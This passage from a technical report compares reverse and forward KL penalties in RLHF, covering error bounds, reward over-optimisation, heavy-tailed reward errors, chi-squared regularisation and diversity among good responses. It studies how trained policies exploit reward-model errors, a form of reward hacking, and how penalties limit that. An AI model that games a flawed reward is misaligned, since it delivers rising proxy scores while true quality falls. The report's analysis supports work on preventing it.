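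The difference comes from the proofs. For both penalties, Aminian and colleagues bound the loss by a sum in which each reward error is multiplied by the difference between the two policies' probabilities. For the reverse penalty, they use the sensitivity to show that the probability difference also shrinks as the reward error shrinks, but for the forward penalty they bound it by a constant.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, proved that the forward penalty also allows a rate of 1/n. Their data consist of noisy scores instead of comparisons, and their algorithm uses a pessimistic reward. They combine the exact formula for the forward-KL shortfall, derived earlier, with the bound that multiplies errors by differences in probability. If the fitted reward never exceeds the true one,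 this gives

loss ≤ (2/β)·Σ (π_true²/π_ref)·e²,

which has the same weights as the second-order formula and is four times as large before we subtract the average error.

This argument requires pessimism. The weights involve π_true, so they are tiny for a bad response that the reference rarely gives. If the fitted reward wrongly ranked that response highest, the forward-KL policy could give it most of the probability, and the bound would not account for the resulting loss. Pessimism prevents this by applying a large margin to rarely sampled responses.

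With a separate reward for every prompt and response, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with the square of the largest ratio π_true/π_ref. The bound has no separate dependence on the rarest response's reference probability, but the ratio can be very large when a rare response is correct. If the only correct response has a reference probability of one in a million and β = 0.1, the ratio is about 900,000 and its square is about 8×10¹¹. The lower bound uses a uniform reference, so it remains unknown whether the square is necessary.

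### The gap in true reward

A developer may care more about the average true reward than about the regularised objective. The gap in true reward, which is the average true reward of π_true minus that of π_fitted, is first order in the error because π_true maximises the regularised objective, not the reward alone. Under the reverse penalty, small errors change the average true reward by about Cov(r, e)/β.

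Reward estimation error can raise the average true reward. In the running example at β = 0.5, overestimating C by 0.1 raises the average true reward from 0.532 to 0.565, but the penalty rises by slightly more, so the objective falls by 0.0023. Underestimating C by 0.1 lowers the average true reward by 0.031, more than ten times the loss on the objective.

Aminian and colleagues bound this gap at order 1/√n for both penalties. For the reverse penalty, they add a 1/√n term to the bound on the regularised loss. For the forward penalty, they add a term for the penalty itself, roughly β·log(1 + R_max/β), and remove its effect by setting β = 1/n. With a penalty this weak, the policy can move much further from the reference, so the coverage constant has to hold for a larger set of policies. In stating the 1/√n rate, they treat that constant as fixed, which seems optimistic.

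### Learning while collecting data

In online learning, each round's policy produces the next response to be scored. Regret is the total loss on the regularised objective over T rounds. If the loss in round t falls as 1/√t, regret grows as √T, but if it falls as 1/t, regret grows only as log T.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, achieve logarithmic regret under the reverse penalty without a coverage assumption. Their optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the fitted reward where the data leave it uncertain, then samples from π_fitted, the Gibbs policy for the raised reward. If the raised reward is never below the true one, the loss is at most 1/β times its mean squared error under π_fitted. Because π_fitted also collects the next observation, the algorithm tends to gather data on the responses whose errors have the most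 weight in this bound.

The regret bound also grows with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still mispredict the reward of a new response. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes this dependence for a simpler method that samples from the current policy without a bonus.

As with fixed data, a weak penalty removes the advantage. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that with K possible responses, T rounds and β below about √(K/T)/log K, every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. For 100 responses and a million rounds, that threshold is about 0.002.

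*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends logarithmic regret to many f-divergences, including the forward KL, when the data are comparisons. The regret bound contains a constant that depends on f. It is 1 for the reverse KL, below 1 for a mixture of KL and χ², and at least 1 for the forward KL. In this report's notation, the forward KL constant is the largest probability ratio w that any reward in the class (or any average of such rewards) can produce, so it may be very large. Logarithmic growth in T therefore doesn't imply that the reverse and forward KL penalties need similar amounts of data.

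Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm that samples some responses in proportion to s_i, the weights in the second-order loss. It did better than their optimistic algorithm in simulations with ten responses, but those simulations tested mixed penalties, not the forward KL alone.

### The assumptions behind the objective

These guarantees require the class of reward functions to contain the true reward, an assumption called realizability. If it fails, part of the error remains however large n becomes. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends the analysis to this case.

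Even under realizability, the results take the regularised objective as the goal. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that justifying an objective by proving convergence to its optimum is a tautology. It also points out a dilemma about β. With unlimited data, a regulariser would normally shrink to zero, but here that would make the language model deterministic, while a fixed β would keep pulling it towards the reference policy.

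The paper instead assumes that an ideal language model exists and that people's preferences reflect its probabilities. The odds that people prefer response a to response b equal the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under that model, raised to a fixed power. Under these assumptions, three training methods converge to the ideal model at a rate of 1/n. One of them closely resembles training with a reverse KL penalty and an added entropy term.

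This provides a target that doesn't depend on β, but it requires the strong assumption that people prefer whichever response the ideal model is more likely to give. People may well prefer a long answer to a short one, even though the long answer usually has a much lower probability because the probability of its content is spread over many possible wordings.

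## Faulty rewards and over-optimisation

More data reduces the random errors in a learned reward, but not its errors on responses that the data never include. A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the reference policy generates and still give its highest score to gibberish. Over-optimisation occurs when training makes such responses common, so that the learned reward rises while the true quality falls.

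### One bad response with a high score

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a single bad response and 0 to everything else, when the bad response also deserves 0. Its probability under the reference is p. The formulas for rewards of 0 and 1 that earlier gave the success rate on a hard problem now give the rate of failure, since neither penalty can distinguish a mistaken 1 from a deserved one. With β = 0.1, the two policies produce the bad response at these rates:

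| p | Gibbs policy | Forward-KL policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.900 |
| 0.000045 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.901 |

The reverse penalty multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(1/β), so the response gets half of the probability when its reference probability p is about exp(−1/β), which is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. It stays rare if p is much lower than this and gets nearly all of the probability if p is much higher. Halving β squares this threshold, so at β = 0.05 a response needs a reference probability of only about 2×10⁻⁹ to get half of the probability.

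The forward-KL policy has no such threshold in p. If β is below 1, the bad response's share approaches 1 − β as p shrinks, as it did for rare correct answers. If β is above 1, normalising over the other responses alone sets λ to about β, so the bad response gets roughly βp/(β − 1), which approaches 0 as p does.

More generally, for an error of size Δ, the reverse penalty keeps the bad response rare if Δ is well below β·log(1/p), whereas the forward penalty keeps a very rare one rare only if Δ is below β. But when p is above about 0.0004, the forward-KL policy gives the bad response less probability than the Gibbs policy does, though the difference is never more than 10 percentage points at β = 0.1.

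A mistaken reward can do harm even when a good response is available. If the running example also includes a worthless response with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 1.5, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 0.15% of the probability. The forward-KL policy at the same β gives it 91%, and the probability of C, the best response, falls from 88% to 2%. The forward-KL policy's average true reward is then 0.035, well below the reference policy's 0.25.

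If the mistaken reward were 1, the same as C's, the worthless response would stay 100,000 times rarer than C under either penalty, because equal rewards preserve the reference odds. This matters for verifiable rewards, where no response can score above 1. A flaw in the checking program does little damage on problems that the reference often solves, but responses that exploit the flaw can outnumber correct answers on problems where the reference is more likely to produce them.

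The probability p should include every response that shares the flaw, such as all answers that flatter the user, not just one wording. The table also describes optimal policies, whereas in a training run a response's reward has no effect until the run samples that response. With p = 10⁻⁹, a run that samples a million responses from the reference has a 0.1% chance of sampling a bad one. The forward penalty's weakness probably matters most when training can reach the bad response gradually, through less extreme versions that also score well.

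### What it costs to make a rare response common

The difference comes from the price of moving probability. Suppose training moves a probability ε from all the other responses, in proportion, to one whose reference probability p is much smaller than ε. For small ε,

- the reverse KL is about ε·log(ε/p) − ε;
- the forward KL is about ε.

With p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01, the reverse and forward KL divergences are 0.151 and 0.010 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.0151 and 0.0010, while the learned reward rises by 0.01. The move therefore lowers the regularised objective under the reverse penalty and raises it under the forward penalty.

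The rarity of the response raises only the first price, because only the reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses.

Each policy stops at the value of ε where the penalty rises as fast as the reward, which increases by 1 per unit of probability. As long as ε is small, the reverse penalty rises at a rate of about β·log(ε/p), which reaches 1 at ε = p·exp(1/β). The forward penalty rises at a rate of β/(1 − ε), which reaches 1 at ε = 1 − β.

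### Regularisation as a game against an adversary

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes regularisation as protection against errors in the reward. In this account, an imaginary adversary lowers some rewards and raises others after the policy has chosen its action probabilities. The penalty determines which changes the adversary may make, and the penalised objective equals the policy's average reward under the worst of them. The policy therefore earns at least that much on average under any reward the adversary could have produced.

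For the reverse penalty, which Brekelmans and colleagues call "forward", the adversary can reduce the reward of each response y by any amounts Δ(y) that satisfy

Σ π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Δ(y) is the reduction in the reward for response y, so a negative value is an increase. Under the reverse penalty, the worst choice against a policy is Δ(y) = β·log w(y), where w(y) is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The reductions therefore fall on responses that training has made more common. For the forward penalty, the limiting case of the general formula is β·(1 − 1/w(y)) plus β·KL(π_ref‖π), which is the same for every response. Apart from that constant, the reduction never exceeds β, however much more likely training has made the response, whereas under the reverse penalty it keeps growing with log w(y).

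At the optimum, the adversary's changes leave every response with the same reward. For example, if the bad response has p = 10⁻⁹ and β = 0.1, the adversary facing the Gibbs policy cuts that response's reward by 1.0 and leaves the others almost unchanged. All the rewards are then about 0, which is their true value, so the Gibbs policy is hedged against the error that the reward model made.

Against the forward-KL policy, the adversary cuts the bad response's reward by 0.33 and raises the others by 0.67, making them all 0.67. The policy therefore earns at least 0.67 under any reward the adversary can choose. It earns 0 under the true reward, so the adversary cannot choose that reward. The Gibbs policy loses its protection in the same way when the bad response is more common. At p = 0.001, the adversary cuts the bad response's reward by 0.69 and raises the others by 0.31.

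The guarantee is exact, but its practical value depends on whether real reward errors resemble the adversary's choices. The penalty and the reference policy determine the adversary's choices, regardless of where the reward model had little data. Weakening the penalty also shrinks the set of errors the policy can withstand.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it requires many judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

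The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They described the gold score's curve with simple formulas in d, the square root of KL(π‖π_ref):

- for reinforcement learning, d·(a − b·log d);
- for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, d·(a − b·d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the second at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it held in tests up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

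Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in true reward. If the true reward is also normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score raises the true reward on average, in proportion to the true reward's share of the total variance. This gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score, but the true reward never falls. So the errors must either have a different distribution or depend on the true reward.

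Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. When the researchers added a reverse KL penalty, the proxy score at a given KL divergence went up, but the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. It fits the theory, since the Gibbs policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same reverse KL, and that property involves only the proxy.

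Later work found curves of the same shape with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when reward hacking occurs in best-of-n sampling, optimising past a certain threshold lowers the true reward.

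The amount of preference data was the main gap in the 2022 results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the reverse KL. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, with both best-of-n and exponential reweighting. It suggests letting K grow with log M, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

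Their theoretical model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy limited to K nats of reverse KL can then gain at most σ·√(2K), even if it is optimised with perfect information about those rewards. A limit on the forward KL would give no comparable bound, because a policy can put half of its probability on the highest-scoring response, however rare, with a forward KL of only 0.69 nats.

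*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares policies optimised for the gold reward with policies optimised for the proxy, and finds that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the reverse KL penalty weakens. The analysis also offers an explanation of why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking.

There are also ways to keep a reward model accurate besides staying close to the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the objective. The researchers derive a link between flatness and reward accuracy and confirm the correlation in experiments. They also find that periodically resetting the reference leads to flatter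 regions with more accurate rewards. As we saw earlier, such resets weaken the overall penalty, so reward accuracy must depend on more than distance from the original model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reverse penalty keeps a rare bad response rare when the reward error is small compared with β·log(1/p). It fails if the errors grow faster than that as the responses become rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a precise form of this condition.

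A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are an example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

We can build such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above some level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The reverse KL is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the reverse KL goes to zero as t rises. For P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 1, the KL is about 0.01 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With the light tail P(t) = exp(−t), it stays close to 1 nat.

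If the errors produce the heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can be barely better than it in true quality, despite its enormous learned reward. The theorem applies to language models because each token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of true quality.

The forward penalty fails under much weaker conditions. Moving a probability of c/t to a set of responses adds only about c/t nats of forward KL, however rare they are. The same construction therefore works for any reward without an upper limit, including a light-tailed one.

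Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the reverse penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, true quality has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution. The independence assumption is hard to relax. In a related model that selects responses with high learned reward, they give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but extreme selection still yields no improvement. The errors are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good or bad ones, so mediocre responses get the highest scores.

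To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, the researchers used open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a Llama model. Most of the reward distributions looked approximately normal, although one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far too little to justify its reverse KL of 13.35 nats. Its forward KL would be only about 0.01 nats, so the gain in reward would still exceed a forward penalty at β = 1.

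This is reassuring about the reverse penalty but not conclusive, because no search can cover all possible sequences. Any reward on a finite set of responses is bounded and so can't be strictly heavy-tailed, which means the theorem concerns rewards that behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. A developer can rule out the problem by clipping the reward, but clipping discards information when extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading program.

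Light tails also don't explain over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score probably falls because error and quality aren't independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences succeeds.

### Chi-squared regularisation

The main proposed alternative, χ² regularisation, penalises large probability ratios more severely. The optimal ratio then rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, whereas the limit for the Gibbs policy is exp(R/β). At β = 0.1 and R = 1, the limits are 11 and 22,026.

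In the first example, with p = 0.001, the χ² policy gives the bad response a probability of 1.1%, compared with 96% and 90% under the two KL penalties. The same limit applies to good responses, so if the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the χ² policy solves it only 1.1% of the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right trade when the data are fixed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error under a policy π is at most

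√(E_ref[w²]·E_ref[e²]),

where e is the error. The second factor is the squared error on the reference's responses, which the data control. The first is one plus twice the χ² divergence, so the penalty directly limits how much the error can grow as the policy moves. The reverse KL doesn't. Moving 1% of the probability to a response with p = 10⁻⁹ costs 0.15 nats but makes E_ref[w²] about 100,000.

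They illustrate this with four responses. The reference policy gives a decent response half the time, two rare ones with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and a worthless one otherwise. The decent response has a reward of ½, while one rare response is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. There is a fair chance that the data contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then swap their values.

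Let n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, and suppose the swap happens. The Gibbs policy gives the bad rare response 96% of the probability and the forward-KL policy gives it 92%, while the χ² policy gives it 0.6% and the decent response 99.4%. Choosing a better β only partly fixes this for the KL penalties. The decent response can get at most about 94% under the reverse penalty and 65% under the forward one, because a β large enough to suppress the bad rare response also keeps the policy close to the reference.

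Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which trains directly on comparisons and combines the χ² and reverse KL penalties. The KL term keeps every probability positive, which their derivation needs, and the χ² term protects against over-optimisation. They prove that χPO's average true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's own average of w. χPO therefore competes with any policy that the reference covers well, even if the reference covers others badly. However, the constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing β without knowing C weakens the √(C/n) in the bound to C/√n.

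In the experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table compares χPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the corresponding method for the reverse KL penalty.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
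| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO does much better with a weak penalty or prolonged training. However, the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so these results are better evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β than that it can achieve higher peak performance.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reaches the χ² divergence from a different assumption, that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ over the reference's responses. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations,

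true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)),

where χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a proxy gain above 1.2 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. In the language model experiment, with the best penalty strength for each method, the median true reward was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a reverse KL penalty. The reference scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. Having some penalty mattered far more than which of the two it was, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

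The difference is clearer when the reward has extreme values. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under the reverse KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

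The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the reverse KL, and that of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), with the χ² from the bound above. The divergence never decreases as its order rises, and Zhang and colleagues kept β = 1 throughout, so some of the added stability may come simply from a stronger penalty. They also made the tails heavy deliberately, because ordinary reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

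None of these experiments included a forward KL penalty, so the prediction that it would let a very rare bad response take 90% of the probability is based on the formula for the optimal policy. It is unknown how closely a real training run would approach that optimum.

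## Diversity among good responses

A policy can earn high rewards while giving nearly the same response every time. This is a problem when people want a choice of story ideas or drug molecules, or when a program samples many proofs and needs only one that works. Researchers often blame the reverse KL penalty. They expect it to make the policy concentrate on one mode (a cluster of likely responses), and a forward KL penalty to make it cover all of them. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the reverse penalty actively narrows the policy, and they recommend forward KL as one of several alternatives.

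By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the reverse penalty prevents mode collapse, because the Gibbs policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference can give. The premise is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* more usefully defines a policy as diverse if it gives high probability to all high-reward responses. Neither the reverse nor the forward penalty guarantees diversity in this sense.

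### What the optimal policies do

The usual belief comes from how forward and reverse KL fits behave, and even for fits it holds only when the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues show in a small simulation that a flexible distribution can match the target with either fit. The diversity of a flexible model therefore depends on whether the optimal policy is itself diverse.

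Small differences in reward can prevent this. Suppose the reference gives two good responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The table shows how many times as likely the better one becomes.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 2.41 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7×10⁴³ | 200 |

At β = 0.001, the reverse penalty multiplies the odds by exp(100), so the Gibbs policy almost always gives the same response. The forward-KL policy still gives the other response 0.5% of the time, so the usual belief is partly right when the penalties are compared at the same β. Even so, a user who draws ten samples has only a 5% chance of seeing the second response. The reverse penalty produces the same 200-to-1 odds at β = 0.019, so for this pair, changing β can affect diversity as much as changing the direction of the KL penalty.

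When the reference policy favours a response with a lower reward over one with a higher reward, β determines which is more likely under the Gibbs policy. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference probabilities are about 1.7% and 0.26% respectively. The two responses are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward response is 1.3 times as likely as the higher-reward one. At β = 0.10, the higher-reward response is 1.8 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. In their trained policies, the more likely response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

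The probabilities of the two responses stay within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. Another pair would balance at a different β, so with many good responses, usually no single β balances them all.

The forward penalty also has a balance point, but its value depends on the other responses. In the running example, B and C become equally likely at β = 0.455 under the reverse penalty and at β = 0.781 under the forward one. As β decreases, the forward-KL policy therefore starts to prefer the rarer, higher-reward response before the reverse-KL policy does. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a forward penalty simply preserves the reference's modes.

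### Equally correct answers

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers score 1, and both optimal policies keep the reference's proportions among them. A decomposition in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple explanation. The forward KL from the reference is the sum of three parts:

- the KL divergence between the two policies' accuracies, treating each as a distribution over "correct" and "wrong";
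- the divergence within the correct answers, multiplied by the reference's accuracy;
- the divergence within the wrong answers, multiplied by the reference's error rate.

Because the reward depends only on accuracy, changing the proportions among the correct responses or among the incorrect ones adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. The reverse KL splits in the same way, but its weights are the trained policy's accuracy and error rate.

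For example, suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 15% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. At β = 0.1 the optimal policies are:

| Policy | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.0002 |
| Forward-KL policy | 0.691 | 0.230 | 0.078 |

Accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.9998 under the reverse penalty and to 0.92 under the forward one, but algebra remains three times as common as geometry. Lowering β does not change this ratio.

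The same 2026 paper proves that for any β above zero, optimal accuracy lies strictly between the reference's accuracy and 1, and presents this "correctness gap" as a drawback of both penalties. The theorem applies to large and small gaps alike. If the reference's accuracy is q and β is small, the gap is about β·(1 − q) under the forward penalty and exp(−1/β)·(1 − q)/q under the reverse. With q = 0.2 and β = 0.001, that is 0.08% under the forward penalty and less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰ under the reverse. The gap therefore matters in practice mainly when the penalty is strong or, under the reverse penalty, when the reference almost never succeeds.

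GX-Chen and colleagues count unchanged proportions among correct answers as a cause of collapse, because a correct answer that is rare under the reference stays rare relative to the other correct answers. This is reasonable if the goal is to find unusual solutions. But the optimal policy hasn't lost any correct answers, and each one is more likely than before training.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which for a single problem equals 1 − (1 − accuracy)^k. Both optimal policies raise accuracy on every problem that the reference sometimes solves, so they also raise pass@k for every k. Yet trained models often have a lower pass@k than the reference when k is large. The optimal policies for a correct binary reward can't explain this, so the cause must be training without a penalty, stopping before the optimum, or a network that can't improve on one problem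 without changing its answers to others.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way training itself reduces diversity. They study gradient ascent on average reward for a softmax policy with one adjustable score per outcome. An outcome's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more probable one's score rises more.

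In the algebra and geometry example, with a single wrong answer and no penalty, the odds of algebra against geometry start at 3 to 1. Under these equations, they rise to about 12 to 1 when accuracy is 90%, 39 to 1 at 99% and 120 to 1 at 99.9%, even though the rewards are equal throughout.

Maximising average reward does not make collapse inevitable if training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty adds its own term to the equations and changes the optimum. Under a reverse or forward KL penalty, the optimal odds remain 3 to 1. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable with or without a penalty is therefore too strong. However, a weak penalty may restore these odds too slowly to matter in a real run, in which case collapse would be common.

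Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by how often it appears in the current group of samples. Without a penalty, the resulting equations have a stationary policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled mostly on one, while the modified version found all four. The method requires a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same outcome. It also depends on the zero point of the reward, which Bradley–Terry data do not determine. For example, adding 10 to rewards of 1 and 0 would change the proportions from 1:0 to 11:10.

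### Raising the reward of rare good responses

If the optimal policy isn't diverse enough, developers can change the reward so that it is. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold for a good response and chooses an anchor z, the good response that the reference is most likely to give. Every good response y then receives the reward

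r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Good responses that are rarer under the reference get larger bonuses. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. During training, the algorithm chooses the anchor from the current batch of samples, so it needs no separate measure of diversity.

Under the reverse penalty, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in the probabilities that the reference policy gives to good responses. In the example with β = 0.1, algebra is the anchor, and the bonus raises the reward for geometry from 1 to 1.11. The Gibbs policy then gives each approach almost exactly half the probability.

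The same bonus is too large for the forward penalty. With these rewards, the forward-KL policy gives geometry 80% of the probability and algebra 13%. A bonus of 0.022 would have made them equal. GX-Chen and colleagues report even coverage under both penalties in their simulations, so those runs may have stopped before reaching the optimum.

MARA was tested on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to choose 1 or 2 at random and write the answer in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model favoured. This loss of diversity occurred under both the reverse and forward penalties. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still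 learned the format.

This result is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference's odds of giving 1 rather than 2, so it gives only one number if the reference already gave that number almost every time. Those odds can't explain runs that ended with only the less likely number. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, combined with chance differences early in training, seems a more likely cause.

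For creative questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They then sampled ten responses to each test prompt, scored them with a different reward model and estimated how many distinct ideas the ten contained. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, two common training methods that compare each response with others to the same prompt.

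| Method | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Distinct ideas in ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

MARA improved some kinds of diversity, but not all. The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so the advantage of MARA's reverse-KL version could be noise. The forward-KL version did better, but there was no forward-KL run without MARA, so the effect of MARA can't be separated from that of forward KL. A measure of how much the responses differ in meaning fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193 for all four trained models.

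The third task was designing molecules that should bind to a target protein and be possible to synthesise. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. In the main comparison, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.8, while REINVENT, an established method, found 6,569. Above the stricter threshold of 0.85, the averages were 1,796 and 1,614. MARA also found more at both thresholds on a version of the task that allowed only one type of chemical reaction. But with a different weight on the reward, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons, so MARA's advantage seems small and dependent on tuning.

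A more basic problem with making all good responses equally likely is that this spreads probability evenly over strings of text rather than over ideas. Suppose a problem has 1,000 sensible solutions and a billion garbled texts that happen to end in the correct answer. If the garbled texts are extremely rare under the reference, an ordinary KL penalty keeps them rare relative to the sensible solutions. The optimal policy under MARA would give every solution and every garbled text the same probability, so only about one response in a million would be sensible. Actual training avoids this extreme because only sampled responses can receive a bonus, but the example shows that the reference's relative probabilities for correct responses are often worth keeping.

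### Changing the divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* keeps the rewards unchanged and replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Li and colleagues also change where the penalty applies. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the reference policy. Problems that the reference solves at least six or seven times, depending on the model, go into a set for preserving existing skills, and the rest go into a set for learning.

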